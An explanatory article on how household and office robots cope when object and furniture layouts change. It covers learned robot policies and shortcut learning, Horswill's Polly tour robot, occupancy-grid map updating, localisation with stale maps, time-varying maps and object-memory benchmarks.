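# Distribution shift in household robots that learn fixed home and office layouts

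## Layout regularities and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a robot practised in and the situations it meets in use. For example, a household robot might learn to fetch a mug that stood to the left of the kitchen sink in every practice run, and succeed nearly every time. Then somebody leaves the mug on the right. The mug, the sink and the instruction are the same, and a person would hardly notice the difference, but the robot has no practice with a mug on that side. It may still find the mug, or it may reach to the left and close its gripper on nothing.

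The layout of a home or office is where its furniture, fixtures and objects stand. A layout regularity is a pattern in where things are, such as the mug being on a particular shelf, the sofa being by a particular wall, or kitchens containing kettles. Robots in homes and offices rely on many of these regularities. A robot may hold one in its program, in a map, in an expectation about where to search or in the movements it has learned, and the effect of a layout change depends a good deal on where the regularity is held.

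### What the robot has learned

A policy is the rule that turns a robot's sensor readings and the instruction it has received into movements. *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill's theory of how familiar surroundings simplify activity, defines a policy as a mapping from states of the environment to actions. This definition covers what an agent does in each state but not how it works that out, so a short lookup table and a neural network with billions of parameters can both be policies.

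Many current robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model as their policy. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain that developers take a network already trained on images and text from the internet and train it further until it outputs robot actions alongside text or instead of it. At each step the model takes in camera images, the written instruction and the current position of the robot's joints. It usually returns an action chunk, a short series of movements that the robot carries out before the model processes new images.

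Much of the training is behaviour cloning, in which the policy learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task. *LA4VLA* (2026) lists the contents of the recording as the camera images, the sequence of actions and an instruction that states the goal. Training adjusts the network until it predicts the recorded action from the images and the instruction. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) writes the policy as an estimate of p(y|x), the probability of each action y given an observation x. This estimate is fitted only to observations in the training data, so the policy's behaviour on observations unlike those depends on whatever the network happened to learn from them.

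Suppose the mug robot has learned from fifty demonstrations, all with the mug to the left of the sink. Two rules fit the demonstrations equally well: "move the gripper to the mug" and "move the gripper to the spot left of the sink". Xing and colleagues use the term shortcut learning for reliance on features that accompany the right action in the data but do not determine it. They trained a real robot on two instructions, C and D, with C always filmed from viewpoint A and D always from viewpoint B. When they gave instruction D from viewpoint A, the robot carried out C.

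### Facts, statistics and conventions

Some layout regularities are specific to one home, such as which shelf a particular mug stands on. A robot can learn such a fact from a map, an earlier visit or demonstrations recorded in that home. It then needs less sensing, because it can drive straight to the shelf and check for the mug only on arrival. It also needs less training, because the demonstrations have to cover only the positions that occur in that kitchen. Kadam and Parsa write that robot learning historically meant training a separate policy for each robot, task and environment, with datasets several orders of magnitude smaller than those used for language models. However, a fact about one kitchen does not help the robot in another.

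Other regularities are statistics that hold across homes. A robot that has never seen a particular kitchen can still expect the mugs to be in a cupboard or near the sink. This expectation is called a prior, and it shortens the search. Priors can also cover how long objects stay in place. In *Which Objects Stay?*, Canh, Zhang and Chong (2026) list typical stays for household objects: one to three days for a mug, five to fourteen days for a chair, one to five years for a sofa and ten years for a counter. They set these figures by hand rather than measuring them. In tests in simulated homes, the order of the objects was informative, but the lengths of stay did not match.

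Facts about one home and statistics across homes can disagree. Mugs in general are moved often, but a particular mug may stay in the same place for months, and Canh and colleagues give this as their reason for learning about each object separately. Likewise, a robot that expects kettles in kitchens will search badly in a home where the kettle is kept in the bedroom. Developers of home robots worry mostly about the opposite mistake, in which a robot assumes that other homes are like the one it knows. In 2026 the Orlando television station WFTV quoted Alper Canberk, a research director at Sunday Robotics, on robots that do well in places they have seen and struggle in a new home. He attributed the difference to whether the model "is learning transferable structure or simply exploiting familiarity".

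Conventions are regularities that people maintain by their own behaviour, chiefly by putting things back. Agre and Horswill point out that shoppers don't need to remember where each grocery store keeps butter, because stores have a dairy section, usually along a wall, that is recognisable from a distance. Similarly, someone who keeps a flashlight in the car, returns it after use and keeps its batteries fresh does not have to plan for a breakdown in the dark before every drive. Many small acts of upkeep like these take the place of memory, search and planning. Agre and Horswill's simulated cook, a program named Toast, relied on such conventions. In *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, Hammond and Converse (1991) argued that a machine that stays in one place for a long time can create and maintain regularities, in addition to exploiting the ones it finds, as research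 on learning had assumed. The mug robot, for example, could put the mug back on the left itself.

Facts about one home, household conventions and statistics about homes in general overlap. A mug on its shelf may be an example of all three, since it happens to be there, somebody in this home is tidy, and most homes keep mugs on shelves. But they fail in different ways. A fact about one home goes out of date when somebody moves one object. A convention lapses when, for example, a new flatmate moves in, and then many objects end up out of place at once. A statistic can remain true of homes in general and still be wrong for the home where the robot works.

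### The parts of a task

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, offer a notation that makes the idea of a shift exact. Their subject is LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and they write each task as five items:

τ = (ℓ, O, E, p₀, G)

Here ℓ is the instruction. O is the set of objects, with attributes such as shape, colour and size. E is the static environment, including the scene geometry and furniture layout. p₀ is a probability distribution over starting states, which specify where the objects and the robot are when an attempt begins. G is the goal, a test that returns 1 if a state satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise.

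A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. It begins in a state s₀ drawn from p₀ and ends after T steps in a state s_T. A policy's performance is the probability that G(s_T) = 1. Experimenters estimate it by the success rate, the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the whole task. A distribution shift is any difference in the five items between training and use.

If the instruction is "put the mug on the tray" and the mug now stands to the right of the sink, only p₀ has changed. *Nexus-VLA* (2026) tests real robots on a shift of this type, called "spatial layout". The experimenters rearrange the object to be moved, its target and the things around them, without changing the objects themselves or the instruction.

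Even a small change in layout can require a robot to move differently. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, sort changes by whether they alter what the policy sees, the wording of the instruction or the behaviour that an expert would show. A new surface colour alters only what the policy sees, so a policy that ignores it still succeeds. A moved mug also alters the correct movement, so a policy that ignores the change fails. According to *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), when two objects trade places, the robot has to approach from another direction or reorder its steps. In that paper's simulated tests, the cloned policy could not recover from such swaps, even with later corrections by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

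When furniture moves, E changes, and p₀ nearly always changes too because the plates move with the table. When the robot enters a new home, O, E and p₀ all change at once because the mugs, the sink and the starting positions are different. The wording of the instruction and the meaning of the goal can stay the same, even though the goal now refers to a different tray. The test is zero-shot if the robot had no training data from that home.

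Zhou and colleagues list an object's initial pose among the attributes in O and also include initial positions in p₀. Their own test of moved objects changes p₀, which is the more natural place for them. They define E to include the furniture layout, but their environment test only swaps the background, for instance one workspace for another, so a good score on it is no evidence about how a robot would handle a moved sofa.

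### How often and how far

Total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ. It is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose the mug was always on the left in training, but in the home it is on the left on 70% of days and on the right on the other 30%. The event "mug on the right" has probability 0 in training and 0.3 in the home. No event has a larger gap, so the distance is 0.3. If the mug were always on the right in the home, the distance would be 1, the maximum.

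If only p₀ changes, the success probability of a fixed policy can change by at most the total variation distance between the old and new p₀. Suppose the robot succeeds in 95% of rollouts with the mug on the left and in 5% with the mug on the right. Its success rate was 95% in training, but in the home it is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 5% = 68%, a loss of 27 percentage points. No policy could lose more than 30 points here, because the mug is out of place on only 30% of days.

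This also shows why a test can be too close to training. In the standard LIBERO test, according to Zhou and colleagues, the instruction, objects, environment and goal are identical to those in training, and the two starting distributions lie within a distance ε that is much smaller than 1. A policy that has merely memorised its demonstrations would keep almost its full score under those conditions. (With the objects in clearly different positions, some models with standard scores above 90% dropped to zero.)

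Total variation distance measures how often the mug is somewhere new, not how far it has moved. If the mug stood on exactly the same spot throughout training, moving it two centimetres gives a distance of 1, and so does moving it to the garage. Zhou and colleagues describe the differences in the standard test as almost invisible to the human eye, but a small physical difference does not guarantee a small ε. The size of a change therefore has to be measured separately, and recordings of real homes give some idea of the sizes that occur.

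For *HD-EPIC*, Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues (2025) filmed nine people in their own kitchens over at least three days each. The participants picked up 9.2 objects a minute and moved them an average of 61.4 cm. About 28% of moves covered 10 cm or less, and about 8% covered two metres or more. Kitchens had an average of 46 fixtures, including counters, cupboards, drawers and appliances, so an object could end up in many different places.

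Over longer periods, furniture also moves. In *RIO*, Wald, Avetisyan and colleagues (2019) collected repeated 3D scans of 478 indoor environments, at intervals ranging from minutes to a few months. Between scans, some objects had moved by a few centimetres to a few metres, and others had appeared or disappeared. Canh and colleagues used 47 of these environments to test maps, counting an object as moved if it was at least 20 cm from its old place. A map that never deleted anything was wrong about roughly 13% of objects at the next scan. Among the ten scenes in *Beyond Controlled Environments* (2020), a bed had moved in one and a sofa in another.

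Six sizes of change cover most of what happens to a robot in a home:

| Change | The mug robot's case | What differs from training |
|---|---|---|
| Centimetres on a counter | The mug stands 10 cm further along | p₀ |
| Another surface | The mug is on the table | p₀ |
| Another room | The mug is in the bedroom, out of view at the start | p₀ |
| Moved furniture | The table, with the mug on it, is by the other wall | E, and usually p₀ |
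| A new home | Another mug, another sink, another kitchen | O, E and p₀ |
| A change during the task | Somebody takes the mug while the robot is reaching | The course of events after s₀ |

The order is only roughly one of difficulty. A shift of ten centimetres can make a memorised arm movement miss, but it won't affect a robot that only needs to find the right room. Furniture can also move without the floor plan changing. In a box-carrying test in *HAF-VLA* (2026), the task score fell by 13 percentage points for one policy and by 30 for another when the experimenters moved the target table 30 cm. In a laundry task, they also put an unfamiliar office chair near the robot's path. A robot may need a different route around such a chair even though everything it has to handle is in its usual place.

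None of the five items covers a change during the task, since p₀ describes only how a rollout begins. Action chunks matter most for such changes because, if a chunk lasts one second, the robot can spend up to a second reaching for a mug that somebody has already picked up.

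## Early robots designed around one office or kitchen

A designer can write regularities into a robot by hand, without training. Horswill's *Polly* (1993) describes such a robot, which gave tours of the seventh floor of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Polly drove along the corridors with a black-and-white camera pointed at the floor. When a pair of legs blocked its path, it stopped, introduced itself and offered a tour, which the visitor could accept by waving a foot. It then led the visitor round the floor and gave a canned speech at each place it recognised. Horswill's *Specialization of Perceptual Processes* (1994) reports that Polly had given more than a hundred tours by the spring of 1993.

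The robot cost less than $20,000, and a single signal processor did nearly all of its computing. The robot processed 15 images a second, each 64 by 48 pixels, and drove at about a metre a second. This modest equipment was enough because certain features of the building made most visual processing unnecessary.

### Polly's assumptions

To decide whether to steer left or right around an office chair, the robot Polly started at the bottom of the image and moved up each column of pixels until it met an edge. The pixels below the edge were carpet, so Polly turned towards the side where the columns of carpet were taller. This procedure was shorter than a general solution, which would measure the distance to everything in view, for instance by matching features between the images from two cameras.

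This works only if the floor is flat and the carpet is plain. On a flat floor, more distant points appear higher in the image. For a level camera at height h with focal length f, a floor point at distance d appears fh/d below the horizon, so doubling the distance halves the gap. Polly's camera tilted downwards, which changes the formula, but Horswill proves in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* that image height still rises steadily with distance. Steering only requires comparing left and right, so the robot doesn't need to convert pixels into metres. The method also requires obstacles to rest on the floor. If the camera is at 60 cm, the edge of a shelf jutting out at 30 cm appears where a floor point twice as far away would be.

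The plain carpet solved a harder problem, telling floor from obstacle. It had no visible texture, so the robot could treat any edge as the start of an obstacle. Two cameras would have struggled with the same carpet because it had no features to match. Horswill's condition also allows a carpet with only fine patterns, provided that every obstacle has some coarser ones and the lighting is even. A filter that passes only coarse patterns will then pick out the obstacles.

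The corridors made it easier to recognise places. A landmark can look quite different from different angles, but in a narrow corridor Polly could approach it from only a few directions, and the steering kept the robot near the middle. The camera's height and tilt were fixed, and office lighting is usually steady. Horswill could therefore store a view of each landmark for each direction of approach, plus a few extras. Most of the 32 stored views were short lists of features, such as a turn on the left or a dark floor. For the kitchen he stored greyscale images of 16 by 12 pixels, which the robot compared with the current image pixel by pixel.

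Finally, the corridors formed a grid, so Polly did not need to plan routes. Every landmark had a pair of coordinates. At an intersection the robot compared the coordinates of the last landmark with those of its destination, and turned north if the destination was to the north. If it missed a landmark, it turned back when it recognised the next one.

### What went wrong in the corridors

The steering failed when something other than an obstacle produced an edge. The ninth floor of the building had shiny tiles, and the robot braked for the reflections of the ceiling lights. The reflections moved with the robot, so it could back away from one until it hit a wall. Horswill first named shadows as the main cause of false braking, but in the later report he named shafts of sunlight instead, because most shadows were too soft to trigger the edge detector. The robot once tried to get around a patch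 of sunlight by driving into an office, and grazed the doorway. During a visit to Brown University, it sometimes drove into a wall because the light was too dim for it to detect the edge between carpet and wall. The department also had a downward staircase, but Horswill did not dare test the robot near it.

Place recognition was the weakest part and depended most on the layout. If a chair was in view when Horswill recorded the image of a landmark, and somebody later moved or turned the chair, the robot could not recognise the landmark until he took a new image. In ten trials in each direction, Polly recognised the kitchen eight times going west and ten times going east. After somebody moved the water bottles in the kitchen doorway, westward recognition failed completely. The lists of features were less affected by such changes, because moving a chair does not usually add or remove a turn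 in a corridor. Sunlight could still cause problems with them, though. According to a comment in the program, one extra view was needed for sunny days when a colleague had left his door open, because the glare made the whole corridor look dark to the camera.

A few water bottles could make Polly fail, but moved furniture did much less harm to its steering. Shortly before the last endurance test, workmen had rearranged the playroom, an open area on the robot's route. Polly still completed roughly 30 laps, with three errors, one caused by a shadow under new ceiling lights and two by sunlight. The new arrangement made it stop and start more often, which drained a weak battery. It still found its way between the furniture because the steering used the current image and stored no positions.

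### Why it flailed when lost

When Polly got lost, it usually overshot its destination and turned round. If it was badly lost, it drove back and forth until it happened to recognise something. One reason was the way the program scored its stored views. It gave each view penalty points for a mismatch in appearance, for the wrong heading and for distance from the last recognised landmark, and allowed a match only up to 70,000 points. The distance penalty was meant to prevent false matches. While the robot drove east, it added 3,000 points for each unit that a landmark lay west of the last recorded position. Neighbouring landmarks were mostly ten units apart, and even a perfect match of features received 60,000 points, so the program would usually reject a landmark to the west however well its features matched.

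If the robot is near the western end of the building but its recorded position is near the eastern end, it rejects every real landmark it passes as it drives east, because each one is on the wrong side of the recorded position, and so the error is not corrected. In the worst case Horswill describes, the robot is at the western edge while its recorded position is east of its goal. The navigation routine keeps turning it west, towards the wall, and another routine, which turns the robot whenever it is blocked, keeps turning it away.

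Polly could not detect that it was lost. It kept a single estimate of its position and acted on it, whereas modern localisation software can keep many possible positions with a probability for each. Polly could partly compensate by using its heading and the side on which it saw a turn to tell which of the two long corridors it was in. Horswill suggested that the robot stop correcting its course when lost, but he had not built this.

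### Assumptions as conditional simplifications

Polly's shortcuts look like a collection of tricks for one building. Horswill argued that a designer can get general lessons out of them by starting from a general robot and simplifying it one step at a time. Each step comes with a condition C, a fact about the place. Two mechanisms are equivalent given C if they produce equivalent behaviour in every environment where C holds. For Polly, the main steps are these:

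| Fact about the place | General computation | Polly's substitute | Repair if the fact is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles rest on a flat floor | Measure distances | Compare heights in the image | Measure distances, e.g. with two cameras |
| The carpet is plain | Tell floor from obstacle | Detect edges | Detect the floor's colour |
| Corridors fix the viewpoint | Recognise a place from any angle | Match a stored view | Store more views |
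| Corridors form a grid | Plan a route | Compare coordinates | Plan over a graph of corridors |

Let H(g) be the set of environments in which the general robot g works, and H(s) the set in which the specialised robot s works. After n steps with conditions C₁ to Cₙ,

H(s) ⊇ H(g) ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

The specialised robot works wherever the general one would, provided all the conditions its design assumes hold. It may also work elsewhere. For example, Polly could drive over plain carpet, where a two-camera system had nothing to match between its two images.

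The list is useful because it ties each fact to one part of the robot. In a building with patterned carpet, the designer has to replace the edge detector but can keep the rest. The list also helps predict how the robot will perform in a building it has never visited. For example, Polly needs a plain floor, so it is likely to have trouble on shiny tiles, where reflections look like edges.

But the conditions depend on how well the designer knows the place. Horswill calls them partial theories of the environment, which need testing like other theories. He used the method mainly to explain mechanisms he had already built, because his first guess at an algorithm was rarely robust. The formal result also covers only complete success under exact conditions, so it doesn't give the probability that a chair will move or how much performance will drop if it does.

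### Toast and the upkeep of a kitchen

Polly relied on people to keep its building in order, while Toast, the simulated short-order cook, did some of the upkeep itself. Agre and Horswill gave it orders such as an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, and divided most objects in its kitchen into materials and tools. A material goes through a fixed series of states. An egg, for example, goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked, and in each state only one action moves it forward. A tool, such as a whisk, has a ready state, and the cook can always return it to that state without affecting anything else.

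At each tick of the simulated clock, Toast picks a material it is already cooking and looks up the next action in a table. If the action needs a whisk and the whisk is dirty, it washes the whisk first. It stores no plan and no record of what it has done. Agre and Horswill prove that this is enough, using the same kind of stepwise simplification. If the cook can always reset its tools, the problem is no harder than one in which tools never get dirty. Tools that never get dirty don't affect the choice of action, so the cook only has to track the state of the food.

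When the kitchen contains several eggs, Toast also has to distinguish the ones it is cooking from the rest. The original version treated any egg that was no longer whole as in use. A later version instead treated eggs on the counter or in the frying pan as in use and eggs in the refrigerator as not in use. It therefore did not have to store which eggs it was using. Agre and Horswill apply the same idea to tools, so a fork in the drawer is available and one in the sink needs to be washed.

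A layout change can therefore corrupt the cook's memory. If somebody left a fresh egg on the counter, the later version would start cooking it, while the original version would leave it alone. A dirty fork in the drawer would be mistaken for a clean one. Neither happens in the simulation, where customers only place orders. The proofs show how much computation the conventions can save, but they don't show how reliably people in a real kitchen follow them.

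Hammond, Converse and Grass (1995), in *The stabilization of environments*, call this sort of upkeep, such as returning a hammer to its usual place, stabilisation. The idea goes back at least to *Learning and Enforcement* (Hammond, 1990), which sorted kinds of stability, proposed strategies for increasing each and discussed the trade-offs. The basic trade-off is between time spent tidying and time spent searching. If returning the mug to its place takes ten seconds and a search takes a minute, tidying saves time only if the robot would otherwise have to search more than one time in six.

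Horswill was able to work around Polly's navigation problems by changing its surroundings because he knew what the robot depended on. During the last endurance test, he put an obstacle opposite the troublesome shadow to stop the robot from veering away from the shadow. Closing the office doors blocked the sunlight. He also rearranged the playroom to make it more like a corridor, and two minutes later the robot drove through without stopping.

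### Assumptions that nobody has written down

Designers can build an assumption into a robot without writing it down. Horswill points out that the code for Polly's steering would not mention a flat floor, except perhaps in a comment. He also warns that designers may unconsciously choose test data that fit their hidden assumptions. Still, a designer had chosen to use an edge detector and could work out afterwards why it was good enough.

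When a policy learns from demonstrations, nobody makes that choice. The mug robot's fifty demonstrations all have the mug on the left, and the trained network may or may not depend on that. Its developers have no list of assumptions to check a new kitchen against. If the robot fails there, they cannot replace the one step that relied on the mug's position, as Horswill could have replaced the edge detector. They can collect more demonstrations and retrain the network, which may well fix the fault without anyone finding out what the assumption was. Because the assumptions are unknown, the people who live with the robot don't know which things to keep in place, and it is harder to judge in advance where the robot will be safe.

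This contrast has limits, because Horswill found many of Polly's weaknesses by following it around the laboratory, and experimenters can study a learned policy in the same way. Xing and colleagues exposed their robot's dependence on the camera viewpoint this way, but they knew where to look because they had built that pattern into the training data. In the fifty mug demonstrations, the counter height, tile colour and kettle position may never have varied either, and somebody would have to think of testing each one.

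## Maps and memories of a home after things are moved

A robot can also record a layout itself by driving around and storing what its sensors detect, usually as a map. A person can open a map and compare it with the room, which is much harder to do with the assumptions inside a trained network. But if somebody moves the furniture, the robot has a stale map, meaning a stored map or memory that no longer matches the room.

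Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum moves the sofa to the opposite wall of the living room. The robot has to mark obstacles on its map, work out its own position and plan a route, and the move causes a different problem for each task.

### Erasing a sofa from the map

An occupancy grid divides the floor into small square cells and stores, for each cell, the probability p that something occupies it. A robot often fills in the grid with a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest surface in many directions. If a beam hits the sofa at two metres, the robot records an "occupied" reading for the cell at that distance and a "free" reading for each cell that the beam crossed on the way. That beam gives no information about the cells behind the sofa.

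Single readings can be wrong, so the robot combines many of them. Programs usually store the log-odds of a cell instead of p:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A cell's log-odds, L, is 0 when its probability of being occupied, p, is 0.5. L is positive when the cell is probably occupied and negative when it is probably free. The robot can combine evidence by adding log-odds. *OctoMap* (Hornung, Wurm and colleagues, 2013) describes a mapping program that does this in three dimensions, with small cubes for cells. In the paper's experiments, the program added 0.85 to L for each "occupied" reading and subtracted 0.4 for each "free" one.

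Each "occupied" reading adds 0.85 to a cell's value, so after 50 readings a cell where the sofa stands has a value of 42.5. Once the sofa has gone, each beam that passes through the cell subtracts 0.4. After 106 beams the value is still 0.1, so the map still marks the cell as occupied. The 107th beam lowers the value to −0.3, and the cell then counts as free.

A value of 42.5 corresponds to odds of about three billion billion to one that the cell is occupied. The program becomes this confident because it treats every reading as new evidence about a cell that never changes. Fifty readings in one afternoon are good evidence that the sofa is there that afternoon, but much weaker evidence that it will be there next week. The more times the robot has recorded the sofa, the longer it takes to correct the map after the sofa is moved. After 10,000 recordings, it would need more than 21,000 "free"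 readings to erase the sofa from the map, or about 35 minutes of looking at the empty spot at ten scans a second.

The usual remedy is to cap the values. Hornung and colleagues kept L between −2 and 3.5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.97. A cell reaches the upper cap after five "occupied" readings, and further ones don't change it. Clearing the cell then takes nine "free" readings, since 3.5 − 9 × 0.4 = −0.1. In the sofa's new place, cells at the lower cap need only three "occupied" readings to flip. The map therefore adds a sofa faster than it removes one, which is safer because the robot might drive into a sofa that is missing from its map. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026) describes capped log-odds as the standard implementation in robotics.

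A lower cap clears moved objects from the map faster but makes the map less stable. With an upper cap of 1, three "free" readings would clear a cell, so three bad readings could erase a table leg. With a cap of 7, it would take 18. Bad readings can occur when a laser sweeps across a flat surface at a shallow angle. One scan can mark a cell as occupied and the next can mark it as free, which leaves holes in the surface. Hornung and colleagues dealt with this by giving "occupied" readings priority within each sweep. They chose their caps by experiment for "mostly static environments" with occasional changes, so the same values may not suit a busy family kitchen.

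No setting helps with a map cell that the robot never observes. If the owner moves a sofa in a room that the robot rarely enters, the map can show the sofa in its old position for months.

### Finding the robot's position

To use the map, the robot has to know where it is. A common modern method called Monte Carlo localisation keeps hundreds or thousands of guesses at the robot's position and heading, rather than a single estimate like Polly's. When the robot drives forward, the program moves every guess forward by about the same distance, with some random variation because wheels slip. It then compares the latest scan with what the scanner would have measured at each guess, according to the map. It draws a new set of guesses from the old one, favouring those that fitted the scan well, so most of the poor ones disappear. After a few rounds, most of the guesses should lie close to the robot's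 true position.

When a sofa has been moved, the robot's true position fits its distance readings less well. Suppose the robot is two metres from the sofa's place on the map, but somebody has pushed the sofa 30 cm towards it. The beams that hit the sofa now measure 1.7 metres, which best fits a guess 30 cm ahead of the true position. The beams that hit the walls still fit the true position. If the robot can see plenty of wall, the program will usually favour the correct guess. If most of the robot's view is filled by large pieces of furniture that have all moved together, the program may favour the wrong guess and discard every guess near the true position. Programs often add a few random guesses in each round so that the robot has a chance to recover.

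*The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes robots that worked in offices and in a care home in Vienna for a combined 104 days and covered 116 km. The longest run without expert help lasted 28 days. The robots made a map with a laser at the start of each deployment and never changed it, even though people, doors and furniture moved. Hawes and colleagues explain that localisation did not get worse because walls and other static features dominated the surroundings. The robots also reset their position each time they docked at the charging station, so errors could build up only between charges.

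Constantly updating the map can make it less accurate. If a robot updates its map while its position estimate is wrong, it can damage the map so badly that it can no longer find its position, according to *Safe and Robust Map Updating For Long-Term Operations in Dynamic Environments* (2023). A robot that is wrong by 30 cm draws the walls 30 cm from where they are, then uses those walls to locate itself. A fixed map becomes increasingly outdated about the furniture, but its walls stay correct. An owner can also have the robot map the home again from scratch, which avoids building on old errors but takes time and has to be repeated after the next rearrangement.

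### Planning a route past the sofa

Once the robot knows its position, it can search the free cells for an efficient route to its destination. The stale map contains two errors. The first is that it shows free floor where the sofa now stands, so the planned route may run through the sofa. The robot will normally detect the sofa as it approaches, stop and plan again. This takes extra time, but the robot discovers the error by following the plan.

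After a sofa is moved, the robot's map still shows an obstacle in its old place. The robot takes a detour, or finds no route at all if the mapped sofa blocks the only way to a door. This error can last a long time because the robot plans its routes to avoid the spot where it would notice the mistake. It can correct the map only if its sensor beams happen to cross the empty spot from elsewhere.

Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SkeNa*, identify moved furniture as a particular cause of failure for robots that navigate by fixed floor plans, although they don't measure how often it happens. Their robot, tested in simulation, gets a rough hand-drawn sketch of the building and matches it to a map it builds as it moves. The sketch leaves out isolated obstacles, so it has fewer details to go out of date. The robot also uses current depth images to decide each movement.

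The STRANDS robots followed a network of routes that the researchers had laid out by hand on the fixed map, and used a depth camera to avoid obstacles that were not on the map. When a robot found no valid path, it could wait and retry, clear its record of temporary obstacles, reverse along its path or ask people for help. In the two deployments of 2015, Hawes and colleagues counted 1,700 such failures. In 707 cases the robot recovered and had no further failure within a minute or a metre of travel. One blockage could therefore produce a series of failures, and the counts do not separate moved furniture from closed doors or people in the way. In the office deployment, the successful recoveries clustered around doors and desks, where navigation was difficult.

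### Maps that expect change

A robot that stays in one building for weeks can learn when its routes fail. The STRANDS robots recorded how long each stretch of a route took and whether they got through. From these records they predicted the chance of getting through at a given time, and chose routes that were likely to be quick and passable. So they could avoid a doorway at the hours when it was usually blocked, even though the map showed it as open all day.

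Earlier maps handled change mainly by gradually forgetting old readings. Krajník, Pulido Fentanes and colleagues, in *Spectral Analysis for Long-Term Robotic Mapping*, write that this keeps up with slow changes but is difficult to use in dynamic, real-world environments. Suppose an office door is open from nine to five on weekdays. During the night the robot forgets that the door was open in the afternoon, so at nine it predicts that the door will be closed. A map that never forgets does no better. The door is open for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so the map gives a 24% probability that it is open, at both noon and midnight.

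Krajník, Fentanes and colleagues, in *FreMEn*, replaced the fixed probability with one that depends on the time t. In simplified form, the idea is:

p(t) = p₀ + a₁ cos(2πt/T₁ + φ₁) + a₂ cos(2πt/T₂ + φ₂) + …

Here p₀ is the average, and each further term adds a cycle with period T, strength a and timing φ. The program finds the strongest cycles in past observations, which for the office door might be daily and weekly. The robot then needs to store only a few numbers for each door or cell, however long it has been observing.

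Krajník, Vintr and colleagues (2018), in *Warped Hypertime Representations for Long-term Autonomy of Mobile Robots*, tested this method and a newer one on a real office door. They trained the models on ten weeks of recordings and tested them on another ten weeks. The best predictions used periods of a day, four hours and a week. The newer method places times on a circle, so that 23:59 is next to 0:01, and groups similar observations together. It made smaller errors than the older method, which has only one smooth wave for each period, so it can't represent a short regular event well, such as a door that opens for ten minutes at noon.

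The rhythms also helped a robot recognise where it was. The robot photographed eight places in an open-plan office every ten minutes for a week, and the models learned which visual features were likely to be visible at which times. On a later test day, the models with rhythms identified the robot's location more reliably than a model that used the features visible most often. One test day is too little to establish how long such a model stays accurate. More importantly, these models can predict only changes that repeat. If someone moves a sofa to the other wall and leaves it there, the robot has to observe the change to learn of it.

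In Spot the Difference, a task from Bigazzi's *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2023), a simulated robot starts with a map of a building in which objects have since appeared, moved or disappeared. It has a limited time to find and correct the outdated parts. An ordinary robot corrects its map only where its errands take it, but this one has to choose where to look. This kind of search would suit a home robot whose owner has just rearranged the living room, if the owner tells it about the change or it notices the first few differences.

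### Remembering where objects were

A robot can avoid a sofa using a grid of occupied cells, but to fetch a mug it also needs to remember which object was where. Each entry in this memory might contain an object's picture or name, its position and the time it was last seen. The robot adds an entry when it recognises an object in a camera image. It calculates the object's position from its own, so an error in localisation also makes the mug's recorded position wrong.

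The robot can check an entry much as it clears a cell. If it has an unobstructed view of the shelf and the mug isn't there, it can delete the entry. If a cereal box hides the spot, it can't tell whether the mug is there and should keep the entry. A robot that deleted every object it failed to see would forget the contents of each drawer as soon as somebody closed it. If it never deleted anything, its memory would fill up with objects that are no longer there. It might also end up with two entries for one mug, in which case it should usually try the more recently seen one first.

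*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a memory of this general kind. The researchers gave GPT Astra, a large model that handles both text and images, control of a humanoid robot and told it to explore a kitchen it had never seen. The robot recorded video, depth images and laser scans, which Astra used to build a simulated copy of the room. Later, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to get it. The medicine was out of view, so the system searched its stored views, found the right drawer, opened it and handed over the medicine. Astra chose from ready-made skills, such as walking to a place or opening a drawer, and the robot needed no training in that kitchen.

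This works as long as the medicine stays in the drawer. If somebody had moved it after the robot explored the room, the stored views would have led the robot to the wrong place, and it would have found out only by opening the drawer. Astra receives feedback after each action and can change its next decision if an action fails, but it would then have to search for the medicine, and the stored views would help only if one of them showed the new place.

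*FINDINGDORY* (Yadav, Ali and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such models can use a long record of a home. In each simulated home, a scripted robot moved 2 to 11 objects while its camera recorded 400 to 3,500 images. The tested model then received the images and one of 60 types of instruction, such as to go to an object that the robot had not touched the day before. It had to pick an image taken where the robot could complete the task.

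GPT-4o succeeded in 27.3% of cases and Gemini-2.0-Flash in 25.7%. On most tasks with several destinations, the models scored close to zero. Poor vision was only part of the reason. When Gemini received only the images from around the moments when the robot handled objects, it named the objects correctly 67% of the time. Longer recordings did not help models without extra training, which often did worse with more images. A smaller model that Yadav and colleagues trained on the task reached about 50% and improved with longer recordings. All of these models are much older than Astra, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model can do.

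Yadav and colleagues also had a navigation policy drive the simulated robot to the chosen place, using the image as its goal. Even when the image was the correct choice, the policy often failed because it had been trained on goal images taken from random positions, whereas the chosen images mostly showed walls and parts of furniture. The robot had taken them while picking something up or putting it down. A navigator that used a map lost only about a quarter of the successes.

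The benchmark is also easier than a real home in one respect, because the robot moved the objects itself and the recording includes every move. In a home, people move things while the robot is charging or in another room, so even a perfect memory of what it has seen would be wrong about where those objects are.

### When remembering is worthwhile

An unreliable memory can still be useful. Suppose the robot takes 30 seconds to check the place where it last saw the mug, and two minutes to search the home. If q is the chance that the mug is still there, checking there first takes 30 + (1 − q) × 120 seconds on average, assuming that a failed check doesn't shorten the search. This is faster than searching the home straight away whenever q is above one in four.

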